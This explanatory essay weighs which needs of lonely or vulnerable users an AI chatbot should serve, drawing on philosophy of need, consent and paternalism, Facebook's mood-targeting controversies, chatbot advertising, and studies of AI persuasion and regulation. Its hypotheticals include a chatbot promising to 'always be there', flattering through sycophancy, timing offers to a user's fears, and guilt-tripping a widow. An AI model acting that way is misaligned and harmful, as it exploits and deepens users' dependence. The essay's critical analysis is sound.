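# Which Needs of Vulnerable Users an AI Should Serve

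## Needs, wants, vulnerability and consent

People use chatbots to draft letters and look things up, and many also tell them about grief, illness, loneliness and fear. Many people use companion apps, which are chatbots that play a friend, partner or confidant. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites company figures from 2024 that put traffic on one platform, Character.AI, at 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of the volume of Google Search.

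An AI system can estimate a user's mood, motives or mental condition from what she writes. Such an estimate is usually called a psychological inference. The system's designers have to decide what it does with the estimate, and whether it should give people what they ask for or what they seem to lack. Philosophers, doctors and lawyers argued about that choice long before chatbots existed, in terms of need, vulnerability, consent and paternalism, and most of those concepts also apply to AI.

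### Three replies to one message

An invented user will help distinguish the terms. She is seventy-four, and her husband died four months ago. She used to sing in a choir but has stopped. Her daughter lives abroad and rings on Sundays. Every night she writes to a chatbot on her phone, and one night she tells it, "You're the only one I talk to."

The chatbot could promise that it will always be there for her, suggest that she ring somebody from the choir this week, or ask her what she hopes her evenings will be like by the spring.

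The promise would probably please her most, but nobody can keep it, since the company may change the model, raise the price or close. It also gives her one more reason to stay at home. The suggestion is meant to protect her from months of isolation, but she may hear it as a brush-off. It is also based on a guess that she lacks people in her life, when she may be missing one particular person. The question lets her decide the direction of her life, which seems respectful. But it does little for a woman too tired to have hopes tonight, and it would be the wrong reply if her message were a sign of danger.

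A tactful friend might please, protect and respect her to some degree in a few sentences, but if the details change, the same reply may no longer do all three. If she loathed the choir and only went for her husband's sake, the suggestion would not protect her from anything. She might also want the promise more each week while benefiting less from it. This is plausible, because a trial of chatbots built to seek a relationship offers evidence that wanting and benefit can diverge. Explaining what has gone wrong in that case requires distinguishing what she needs from what she wants.

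### What makes something a need

The philosopher David Wiggins gave an influential account of the difference between needs and wants in "Claims of Need" (1987, revised 1998). A person needs something if going without it harms her, whether or not she has ever thought of it, but she can want something that does her no good. Needs and wants often overlap, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* points out, people also want things they do not need and fail to want things they do.

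Wiggins gave the idea a fairly exact form, which *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) restates in terms of possible futures. The definition covers only futures that could realistically follow from the present without a miracle or a serious wrong. The widow needs a thing if there is some later time at which she is unharmed in at least one of these futures, but only in futures where she has that thing.

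By this definition, she needs company if she is well next spring only in futures where she has it regularly. She does not need the chatbot, because in some of those futures she has gone back to the choir and deleted the app. The chatbot is at most a "satisfier", the literature's word for one of several things that might meet a need. But if she were housebound in a village with no bus and nobody left to ring, every future with human company might be unrealistic, and then she could need the chatbot. Companies that sell companionship to isolated people will like this argument. It has some merit, but it assumes that a chatbot supplies what company supplies, and no definition can settle that.

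Wiggins also grades needs by how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent, how "entrenched" the need is (how little anyone can do to alter it) and how easily something else could replace the thing needed. He calls a need "vital" only when the harm is bad, the need is entrenched and substitutes are scarce. On this test, the need for company looks vital, but the need for a particular app does not.

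Colton thinks the harm-avoidance picture leaves out risk. Read strictly, it implies that nobody needs a seatbelt, since a person without one may never crash. But people do need precautions, so Colton extends the definition to cover them. The extension matters for the widow because most of the harms she faces are possible rather than certain. She needs somebody to check on her during the winter, even though she may well get through it without such checks.

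In 1984, Harry Frankfurt distinguished needs that come from a desire a person could drop, needs that come from a desire she cannot get rid of, such as an addiction, and needs that do not depend on desire, such as a sick person's need for medicine. Going without harms the addict as well as the sick person, so Frankfurt gives both needs moral weight. It seems to follow that a product could create a need in someone who had none. If the widow comes to crave the nightly exchange and cannot stop, taking it away will hurt her, and the company could cite that hurt as a reason to keep providing it.

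The political theorist Brian Barry rejected the whole approach in 1965. He argued that every claim of need is short for "she needs this in order to do that", and that the only interesting question is whether "that" is worth doing. If someone says Mary needs a hat, for example, it makes sense to ask what for. Wiggins answers that some needs are different. We don't ask what a baby needs a clean nappy for, because avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means here.

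That answer is convincing for nappies but helps less with the widow, because people who agree that she should not come to harm can still disagree about where harm begins. Suppose she eats, sleeps and gets by. David Miller sets the threshold at a minimally decent life by the standards of one's own society, and she may already meet it. Colton argues that the everyday notion of need sets it higher, at a life that is going well, and on that view she has unmet needs. Elizabeth Anscombe spoke of flourishing. The survey article *Basic needs in normative contexts* (2021) reports that theorists mostly reserve "basic" for needs whose neglect causes serious harm, though not necessarily death. A designer who sets the threshold at flourishing will find unmet needs in nearly every user, and so nearly unlimited grounds for stepping in.

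### Rival lists of needs

David Braybrooke (1987) asked what people must have to fill the roles of citizen, parent, householder and worker. His list of needs includes food, rest, education, recreation and companionship. The roles of parent and worker are less useful for judging the needs of a retired woman with a grown daughter, who has largely left both behind. Len Doyal and Ian Gough (1991) named only two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to deliberate and choose, and placed "significant primary relationships" among the intermediate needs that support them.

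The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan drew up a different short list. Their self-determination theory, set out at length in "The 'What' and 'Why' of Goal Pursuits" (2000), names three basic psychological needs. Autonomy means acting from motives one recognises as one's own, and is compatible with relying on other people. Competence means being effective at what one takes on. Relatedness means being close to others, caring for them and being cared for in return. Deci and Ryan hold that people in every culture do better when these needs are met and worse when they are not, so evidence could show that the list is wrong. Critics have doubted whether autonomy matters as much outside individualist societies, and Deci and Ryan reply that these critics have mistaken autonomy for independence.

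Kirk and colleagues apply this theory to relationships between people and AI systems. They identify dilemmas within a single person, between well-being now and later, or between enjoying an AI companion and keeping up human bonds. They also argue that the significance of such a relationship comes mainly from the user's perception of it, and that whether the system feels anything is largely irrelevant. If relatedness depends on how close one feels, the promise might supply some. Wiggins's test is harder to pass because it depends on whether she actually comes to harm, however close she feels.

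Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's surroundings. Nussbaum includes being able to grieve under emotions, which is a reason for caution in designing a chatbot to cheer the widow up. If she has friends within reach and chooses not to see them, Nussbaum's approach implies that nobody has wronged her, because she still has the capability for affiliation, but on Deci and Ryan's approach she may still lack enough relatedness.

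London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the capability approach into a small mathematical model of what it is for an AI system to assist someone. They write

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for the resources a person has, s for conditions in her society, c for her own characteristics, and f for the use she makes of the resources. The result, b, is a bundle of "functionings", things she does or is. Her freedom, Q, is the set of all the bundles she could reach by choosing different resources and different uses. A chatbot adds something to x. Whether Q grows depends on the rest: on whether her town has a bereavement group (s) and whether she can hear well enough to enjoy one (c). Over a longer stretch Q might even shrink while x grows, if a year of effortless conversation left her out of practice with people, since that would be a change in c. London and Heidari add that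 making good a deficit is not yet assistance. The help has to serve projects that matter to her, or it risks becoming unjustified paternalism or domination.

Relativists have long objected to such lists. Soper, reviewing Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* in an article of the same title, observes that relativists have little quarrel with the claim that everyone needs to avoid serious harm, but object once somebody specifies what that requires. So theorists who avoid the dispute by staying abstract are of little use to policy. Distinguishing needs from satisfiers partly answers the objection, because two people can share a need for recreation even if one meets it through music and the other only by spending time in the mountains.

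Ordinary speakers do not seem to share the philosophers' concept of a basic need. In the survey study *Broad, subjective, relative* (2023), participants split over whether a basic need involves avoiding harm, tended to count what people require to flourish, and strongly denied that basic needs must be the same for everyone. The researchers suspect that some participants were thinking of satisfiers, the particular things that meet a need, such as sushi rather than food. Even so, a chatbot that asks the widow what she needs should not assume that she will answer in Wiggins's sense of the word.

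Even an undisputed need does not always take priority over a want. James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between exercise equipment, which serves their health, and an extension to their library, which they merely want. Griffin thought it would be odd to owe them the equipment rather than the extension. If the widow knows she ought to get out more but prefers to spend the winter sorting her husband's letters with a chatbot's help, her well-informed want may deserve priority.

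### Wants that deprivation has shaped

Griffin's argument relies on the want being well informed, but some wants are shaped by deprivation. Philosophers now call these adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) described how people stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox in the fable. Amartya Sen's standard illustration is a survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, which asked widows and widowers about their health. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only about one in forty widows, even though widows there were badly deprived. Sen thinks the women had learned to expect little.

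The invented widow could change in the same way. For the first month she waits for the phone to ring. By the fourth she says she prefers a quiet house, and means it. A chatbot that takes this preference at face value will serve her resignation and may deepen it. Kirk and colleagues point out that the usual method of aligning an AI system with its user treats the user's goals as stable and formed outside the conversation, even though long use of the system can change them.

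The concept of adaptive preferences is easy to misuse, because anyone can dismiss any want as adaptive, and the people whose wants are dismissed this way are mostly poor, old or female. Serene Khader tries to prevent this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For Khader, a preference counts as adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in bad conditions, and she would plausibly revise it on reflection and under better conditions. The test therefore depends partly on what she would come to think, which is close to the "reflective endorsement" that some writers propose as a rule for AI. Finding that out means talking to her, which favours the question over both other replies.

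### Vulnerability and who must answer for it

There is still the question of who is responsible for meeting the widow's needs. On one common view, any stranger who can help has a duty to meet extreme needs, while the need for love or moral support is the responsibility of those already close to the person. That would leave the widow to her daughter and the choir. Kimberley Brownlee (2020) disagrees, arguing that people need social connection so badly that there is a general duty to keep a socially deprived person company when nobody has a special responsibility for them.

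Robert Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) argues that we have special duties to children, friends and clients because their interests depend heavily on what we do, whether or not we promised them anything. Goodin rejects the usual explanation that such duties come from a promise or a role somebody accepted. On his account, the duty is heaviest for whoever can do most to protect the person. A company whose chatbot the widow talks to every night, and which can change what she reads with one adjustment to the software, has considerable power over how her winter goes. By Goodin's argument, it owes her protection even if its terms of service disclaim any such duty.

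Goodin worried about exploitation as well as neglect. He objected to a relation of dependence when power is unequal, the weaker party needs what the relation provides, she can't get it elsewhere, and the stronger party can give or withhold it at will. "You're the only one I talk to" comes close to stating the third condition. Goodin's argument points towards making her less dependent as part of the remedy, but the promise makes her more dependent.

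A critic can fairly reply that this asks too much of whoever happens to be nearby. A chatbot provider has millions of users and did not cause most of their troubles. Defenders of need-based duties answer a similar worry about "bottomless pits" by letting the weight of a need vary with the relationship, the resources available and the burden on the helper. That seems right here too. A firm that markets companionship to the bereaved has sought out their dependence, so it has less reason to object to such a duty than the maker of a spreadsheet assistant in which someone happens to confide.

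In *Vulnerability* (2014), Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people. The widow has it because she is ageing and can grieve. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as her husband's death or her daughter's move abroad. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive or unjust relationships and institutions, or from attempts to help that make things worse. This category is useful because it directs attention to the helper. If the chatbot relieves her loneliness so well every night that she lets her last friendships lapse, it has added a pathogenic vulnerability to the ones she had.

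Many people dislike the word "vulnerable", with some reason. In "The Vulnerable Subject" (2008), Martha Fineman argues that everybody is always vulnerable and that talk of "vulnerable populations" stigmatises the people it singles out. Critics of the language of need similarly say that it casts people as passive recipients and invites others to decide for them. A system that flags the widow as vulnerable because of her age and her loss might then use shorter words and decline to discuss her investments, even though she may have managed the family's money for forty years. Florencia Luna addresses this problem in a 2009 article subtitled "Layers Not Labels" by describing vulnerability as layers that a person can acquire and shed, each concerning something specific. The widow is more exposed than most people to a voice that offers never to leave her, but not necessarily to errors in financial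 calculations.

### Consent and the capacity to give it

For the widow to remain the one who decides, she must give informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by someone who is able to decide and understands what she is agreeing to. She gives informed consent to mood tracking if the company tells her in plain words that the software will estimate her mood from her messages and how the estimate will be used, she understands the explanation, and she could refuse and still keep chatting.

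Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person actually authorises what somebody does to her. In the second, she meets an institution's rules, for example by signing a form. If the widow ticks a box under thirty pages of terms, her consent can be valid in the institutional sense even though she has authorised almost nothing. Her consent may also fail to be voluntary, a problem familiar from clinical care. If the chatbot has become her only company, having to agree or lose access puts more pressure on her than is apparent on the screen.

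Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. On the night of the funeral, the widow might lack the capacity to decide whether to sell the house but still have the capacity to decide whether to talk to a chatbot. In a 1988 article on patients' consent to treatment, Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso divided capacity into four abilities that a doctor can check: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that they apply to oneself, and reasoning with them. In her case, appreciation needs the most attention, because she may know that chatbots are software and yet not quite believe it of this one.

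In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and provides that an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. Grief does not show a lack of capacity either, so a designer who infers incapacity from sad messages sent at two in the morning has not applied the Act's test.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

Paternalism is interfering with someone's choice, or acting without her agreement, for her own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* starts from the principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's liberty may be interfered with only to prevent harm to others. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Paternalism*, Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, is done without her consent, and is done only because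 the person interfering believes it will do her good.

The suggestion about the choir is not paternalism by this definition, because she can ignore it without consequence. It would be paternalism if the app locked itself at eleven each night to protect her sleep, without asking her. A chatbot that gradually becomes duller over the evening, without telling her, falls between the two. She has not consented, because she doesn't know it is happening, and whether it interferes with her autonomy depends on whether she had a right to know. Dworkin concedes that the condition about interference is the trickiest, and gives the example of a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal.

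Mill allowed one kind of exception. If a man is about to step on to a damaged bridge and there is no way to warn him, one may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. A soft paternalist would then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Joel Feinberg developed this position most fully, in *Harm to Self* (1986), and held that others must respect a voluntary choice. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop the man anyway. If the widow believes that a night-shift volunteer is typing the replies, a soft paternalist would have the chatbot interrupt to correct her, then carry on if she still wishes to. A hard paternalist could approve of a cap on her nightly messages even if she knows exactly what she is writing to and has thought it over.

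Writers define soft paternalism slightly differently. Dworkin's version permits interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary and informed. Arneson (1998) says in *Paternalism* that interference can be justified only when the person did not choose in a substantially voluntary way, which leaves room for it to continue as long as the defect in voluntariness lasts. The difference doesn't matter for a confusion that one sentence can clear up, but it is large for a grief that clouds someone's judgement for a year.

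The case against hard paternalism holds even if adults judge their own interests poorly. Mill thought a person's own way of arranging his life was best because it was his own. Kantians add that overriding a competent adult treats her as a means to her own good. In favor of paternalism, a restriction now may protect a person's ability to choose later, and people might agree in advance, if asked, to limits on what they do in a bad state. The widow could actually agree to such a limit by telling the chatbot on a good afternoon to send her to bed at eleven on bad nights. Her prior consent would remove most of the paternalism, though she may still object when the chatbot tells her to go to bed.

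It also matters whose standards make her choice a mistake. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, distinguishes interference that appeals to values within the person's own outlook, including those of her "ideal" self, from interference that appeals to a standard wholly outside it. Suppose she has told the chatbot that she wants to sing at her granddaughter's wedding in June. Reminding her in March that rehearsals have started appeals to her own aim, while telling her that people her age ought to have at least four friends appeals to an outside standard. The internal kind is easier to defend, but the chatbot can only estimate what her ideal self would want, and a wrong estimate could lead it to override her actual wishes in the name of her own values.

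### Manipulation

Manipulation influences someone by exploiting a weakness in how she decides, without giving her reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, add that the influence is hidden. They distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's power to decide, and from coercion, which takes away her acceptable options. Telling the widow that the choir meets on Tuesdays and that singing used to cheer her up is persuasion. Threatening to delete her husband's stories, which she has spent weeks typing in, unless she renews her subscription is coercion. The company manipulates her if it has learned that she is most afraid of the empty house at about ten and times its offers for that moment.

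Manipulation does not require a lie. One of Susser and colleagues' examples is the ride-hailing company Uber, which showed drivers who tried to log off how close they were to earning some round sum. The figure could be accurate. The message worked because people dislike stopping just short of a goal, even one that someone else has just set for them. A message telling the widow that tomorrow will be her hundredth night in a row would work in the same way. Influence with a good purpose can also be manipulative. On Susser and colleagues' account, nudges, which steer people by how a choice looks while leaving every option open, are manipulative in some cases but not in others. A chatbot that pushed the widow back to the choir by playing on her guilt about her husband would be manipulating her towards something she may well need.

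Susser and colleagues argue that the deepest harm of manipulation is the loss of autonomy, because the person can no longer recognise the decision as her own. By that standard, the promise "I'll always be here" is manipulative if a company's staff chose it after finding that bereaved users who read it keep paying, and they hide that reason from her. The case is harder if no one chose it. Language models tend towards sycophancy, which is unjustified agreement or flattery, and a model might produce the sentence only because people preferred warm answers during its training. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as steering someone towards the manipulator's ends, and it is doubtful that the model has any, though the company does. Once the company's staff know how the sentence affects lonely people, leaving it in place is their decision.

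## Reading users' moods to sell advertising

A chatbot company that learns how lonely people react to a sentence can use that knowledge to keep them subscribed. It can also use it for advertisers, such as a bank or a cosmetics brand that pays to reach people in a particular mood. In that case, the user has not agreed to the guess about her mood or to the purpose it serves. Facebook faced this complaint twice in the 2010s, first over an experiment and then over a sales document.

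### The news feed experiment

People's friends on Facebook post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm picks which posts appear in each user's News Feed. For one week in January 2012, the company altered this selection for 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread from user to user.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment in which software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. The software then hid some of the positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. For two control groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random. Users could still see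 all of a friend's posts by visiting that friend's page.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in users' own posts. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand and about four more negative words per ten thousand. Hiding negative posts had a similarly small opposite effect. The largest difference was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argue that even the smallest mattered at Facebook's size, because it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013.

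It isn't clear that anybody's mood changed. A word counter treats "happy" as positive even in "not happy", and people may tactfully keep good news to themselves when their friends seem glum. The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than their control group. A company that depends on its users' activity would care about that drop, and the paper describes the study as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

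Facebook did not tell people they were in the experiment or ask their permission. Kramer and colleagues wrote that every user accepts the company's Data Use Policy on joining, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell University, where Hancock taught and Guillory was a graduate student, decided that the project fell outside its ethics programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), stood by the decision to publish. US federal rules on human research treat informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice in most cases, but they did not bind Facebook, a private company. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's methods might not have been fully consistent with either principle.

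The wording of Facebook's policy gave only weak support to the claim that users had consented. Kashmir Hill reported in Forbes in June 2014 that the version in force during the experiment did not mention research, and that Facebook added the word four months later. Accepting the policy might count as consent in Faden and Beauchamp's institutional sense, but hardly anyone who joined to see family photographs had authorised a test of their emotions.

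The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the experiment in Nature that summer. They argued that Facebook was already filtering everyone's feed, with emotional effects nobody had measured. In their view, if Facebook may change the filter to improve its product, it should also be free to study the filter's effects on people and publish the results. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the ordinary feed was neutral. But it also implies that users had not knowingly agreed to the ordinary feed's emotional effects either, so it helps Facebook less than it seems to.

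Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, looked for the same effect on Twitter without altering what users saw, because they thought manipulation on that scale raised ethical concerns. They analysed the emotions in what a random sample of users saw and wrote over a week.

### The leaked sales document

The second episode had no scientific purpose. The Australian's *Facebook targets ‘insecure’ young people* (2017) described a confidential 23-page document that two senior Australian Facebook executives had prepared, and a presentation for one of the country's four largest banks. The material covered 6.4 million young people in Australia and New Zealand: 1.9 million at high school (average age 16), 1.5 million students and 3 million young workers. According to the newspaper, the executives claimed that Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and other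 activity when young people felt "stressed", "defeated", "anxious", "useless" or "a failure", and so identify when they "need a confidence boost". The executives had also drawn up a weekly timetable: "Monday-Thursday is about building confidence; the weekend is for broadcasting achievements."

Facebook first apologised to the newspaper, promised an investigation and said the research had skipped its review process for sensitive data. In a firmer public statement, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, the company denied offering tools to target people by emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, had never been used to target advertising and was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves.

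The denial and the document could both be accurate. A bank that knows sixteen-year-olds feel unsure of themselves from Monday to Thursday can buy ordinary advertising for sixteen-year-olds on a Tuesday, without any option to target insecure users. That would be cruder than following one girl's mood through the evening, but its purpose is much the same.

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. On 9 April 2025, she testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee that Facebook could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or like a failure, and that it shared this information with advertisers (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). She alleged that if a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated that as a good moment to sell her a beauty product. She added in writing that such targeting was widespread throughout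 her years there, and that she could not recall top executives showing concern for the teenagers' well-being (Wynn-Williams, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*).

Her testimony deserves weight because she worked closely with those executives and spoke at some legal risk. But she worked in policy, not on building advertising products, and the evidence she cites in her written answers is indirect. She points to a patent application for estimating personality from users' messages, which shows the company had considered the idea, and to a public guide from 2016 on how brands could "tap into emotions". Neither shows an advertiser receiving a signal about one particular girl. Senator Richard Blumenthal said at the hearing that a document she supplied showed Facebook's advertising division developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. If so, it is stronger evidence.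 Meta, as the company is now called, has dismissed her memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations.

Polly Mackenzie, who directed a charity concerned with money and mental health, explains in *Is Facebook tipping-off advertisers about your mental health?* why the timing of an advertisement could do harm. She observes that most people spend more when they feel low and have to pay the bills afterwards.

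A teenager who feels worthless may well have a need in the report's sense, for competence or for friends. Someone who noticed could tell her the photograph was fine or ask what had happened at school, but the advertiser who learns of the same need offers her mascara. Even if the mascara cheers her up, the seller did not choose it because it was best for her, and she cannot know why it appeared just then.

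### Advertising in chatbots

Facebook had to guess users' moods from their posts and deleted photographs, but people tell chatbots how they feel. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose advertisements and other content. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that the company collects a user's prompts, the replies and any feedback, as well as what other people tell the assistant about that user.

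Meta (2025) says it does not show people advertisements based on conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. In an example from MacRumors (2025), someone who chats about hiking may see advertisements for hiking boots. People can opt out only by not using the assistant. The privacy company Proton lists the EU, the UK and South Korea as exceptions to the change. Under a rule announced in January 2023, Meta uses only age and location to choose advertisements for teenagers.

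In a letter asking the US Federal Trade Commission to suspend the practice, the campaign group EPIC argued that conversations are far more sensitive than ordinary records of behaviour because they may reveal relationships and mental health problems. Meta's exclusions address part of this concern, but they are lists of topics, and a need can turn up under any topic. The widow's remark that the chatbot is the only one she talks to does not mention an illness, so Meta could use it commercially unless it classes loneliness as a health topic.

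OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and has since expanded them to other countries, including the UK, Brazil and Japan. The ads appear on the free and cheapest paid tiers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches them to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to ads. It labels them, keeps them visually separate from the answer and promises that they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks.

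OpenAI also keeps advertisements away from conversations about health, mental health and politics, and from users who say they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be under 18. According to its help page, the company may accept some health and financial advertisers that meet strict criteria, but will not place their advertisements beside sensitive conversations. These protections depend on inference. The software has to estimate age to protect a fifteen-year-old who lies about hers, and has to recognise the subject to protect someone describing a panic attack. A blanket ban on psychological inference would therefore rule out the safeguards too, so what the company does with an inference matters more than whether it makes one.

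The rule covers what may appear "near" a conversation, but OpenAI's announcement leaves unclear whether Tuesday's talk about an empty house may help choose the advertisement beside Wednesday's recipe. Users can switch off personalisation and the use of past chats. On the free tier they can also refuse advertising altogether, but then get fewer messages a day. For most people that is a fair offer, but the widow would lose some of the company she has come to rely on.

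Commercial pressure could also loosen the rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the mixture of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) connects his change of mind with leaked projections of a $14 billion loss. The main worry in the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) is whether voluntary safeguards will hold once advertising is central to the business. Nothing in the rollout so far shows OpenAI breaking its promises, but the company could rewrite most of them without anyone's permission.

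### How well models infer and persuade

Researchers were predicting personality from Facebook "likes" years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science*, a review, cites work in which advertising tailored to these predictions changed what people bought. Language can also carry signs of illness. Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018) compared the Facebook posts of 683 hospital patients with their medical records. Given two patients, only one of whom was later diagnosed with depression, their model picked out that patient about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

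Language models can infer personal traits from text without special training. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other models comments by Reddit users and asked for facts such as age, income and place of birth. The models' first guesses were right up to 85 per cent of the time. Personality is harder to infer. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had GPT models estimate it from Facebook status updates and found an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers. That is too weak to reveal much about one person, but it could still make advertising to millions of users more effective.

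A chatbot can also ask questions that draw out revealing information. When Peters, Matz and Moran Cerf tested a GPT-4 chatbot in live conversation (2024), the correlation averaged about 0.22 in fairly natural chat and 0.44 when they instructed the chatbot to seek such information. Participants did not seem to enjoy the second kind of conversation any less. A company could therefore improve its estimates by having its chatbot ask users about themselves, and users might simply find it attentive.

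Evidence on persuasion is stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI system raised it by about 21 pence.

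The advantage seems to come from volume. An unrestricted system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Most of the effect on opinion had faded when the researchers asked again five to ten months later, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This would matter little to an advertiser, because the effect only has to last until the purchase.

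None of this required knowing what anyone lacked. Studies that do test tailoring disagree. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts one experiment, in which messages fitted to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with another that found only small gains from personalisation. So a company that knows the widow is lonely cannot necessarily sell her whatever it likes. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that relationships can make messages unusually effective. The persuaders in their experiments were strangers to the people they addressed, while the widow has talked to her chatbot every night for months.

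The findings also concern conversation, so OpenAI's separation of answers from advertisements matters more than labeling the advertisements. A picture of a meal kit beside the chat has little in common with a persuader that makes 37 claims. The risk would be far greater if a sponsor could influence the conversation itself, and OpenAI has said it will build new ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT.

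### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has two prohibitions that might apply, both in force since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation. A regulator would have to show that:

1. somebody sold, put into service or used an AI system;
2. the system deployed subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
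3. the aim or effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
4. a person therefore took a decision she would not otherwise have taken; and
5. this caused significant harm to her or to others, or was reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) covers exploitation, whether or not the technique is hidden or deceptive. It applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation" and materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, give extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations. They also say that nobody has to intend the harm, that harm may build up over time, and that common, lawful advertising practices are not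 in themselves manipulative.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude loneliness from "social situation" because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it could still fall under the clause on manipulation. Grief is not specific to one group either. The widow, at seventy-four, might be covered because of her age if a system exploited a weakness that came with it. A lonely man of forty would have to rely on the manipulation clause.

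Neither clause could apply to Facebook's conduct in 2012 or 2017, and the experiment would probably have been lawful under both anyway. A filter that only matches words against a list may not count as an AI system, although the ranking algorithm around it probably would. The technique was hidden, but a change of one word in a thousand is hardly a material distortion, and it is difficult to name a decision that anyone made because of it. It is also uncertain whether the experiment harmed anyone. Anyone who used Facebook in English could be selected, and the paper reports no attempt to exclude minors or people with depression, so a few people might have had a bad week even though the average effect was small.

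The practice Wynn-Williams describes comes much closer. Targeting a thirteen-year-old with advertisements when she deletes her photograph exploits a weakness largely related to her age. A regulator would still need proof that the timing changed what girls bought and that the harm was significant. Buying one mascara would not meet that standard, but the effects of months of slimming advertisements might. The case is weaker if Facebook only gave a bank a timetable of teenage moods, which would be consistent with its own account, because the system need not have singled out anyone at a bad moment.

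Neither prohibition depends on whether the user consented, and neither forbids inferring the user's mood. The EU's Digital Services Act protects teenagers more directly. It bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and it doesn't require proof of harm. Such a rule is easier to enforce, but it doesn't protect adults who are going through a hard time.

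### Information fiduciaries

Doctors and lawyers learn our weaknesses because we have to tell them, so the law treats them as fiduciaries, who must act in the interests of the people who trust them. In "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating many online companies in a similar way. These companies invite users' trust and know a great deal about them, while users know little about the companies and cannot check what they do. Balkin would give the companies duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. They could still earn money from advertising, but could not use what they knew about users to betray or manipulate them. Part of his reasoning was constitutional, since American courts often protect the sharing of information as free speech but let the state forbid a lawyer to trade on a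 client's secrets.

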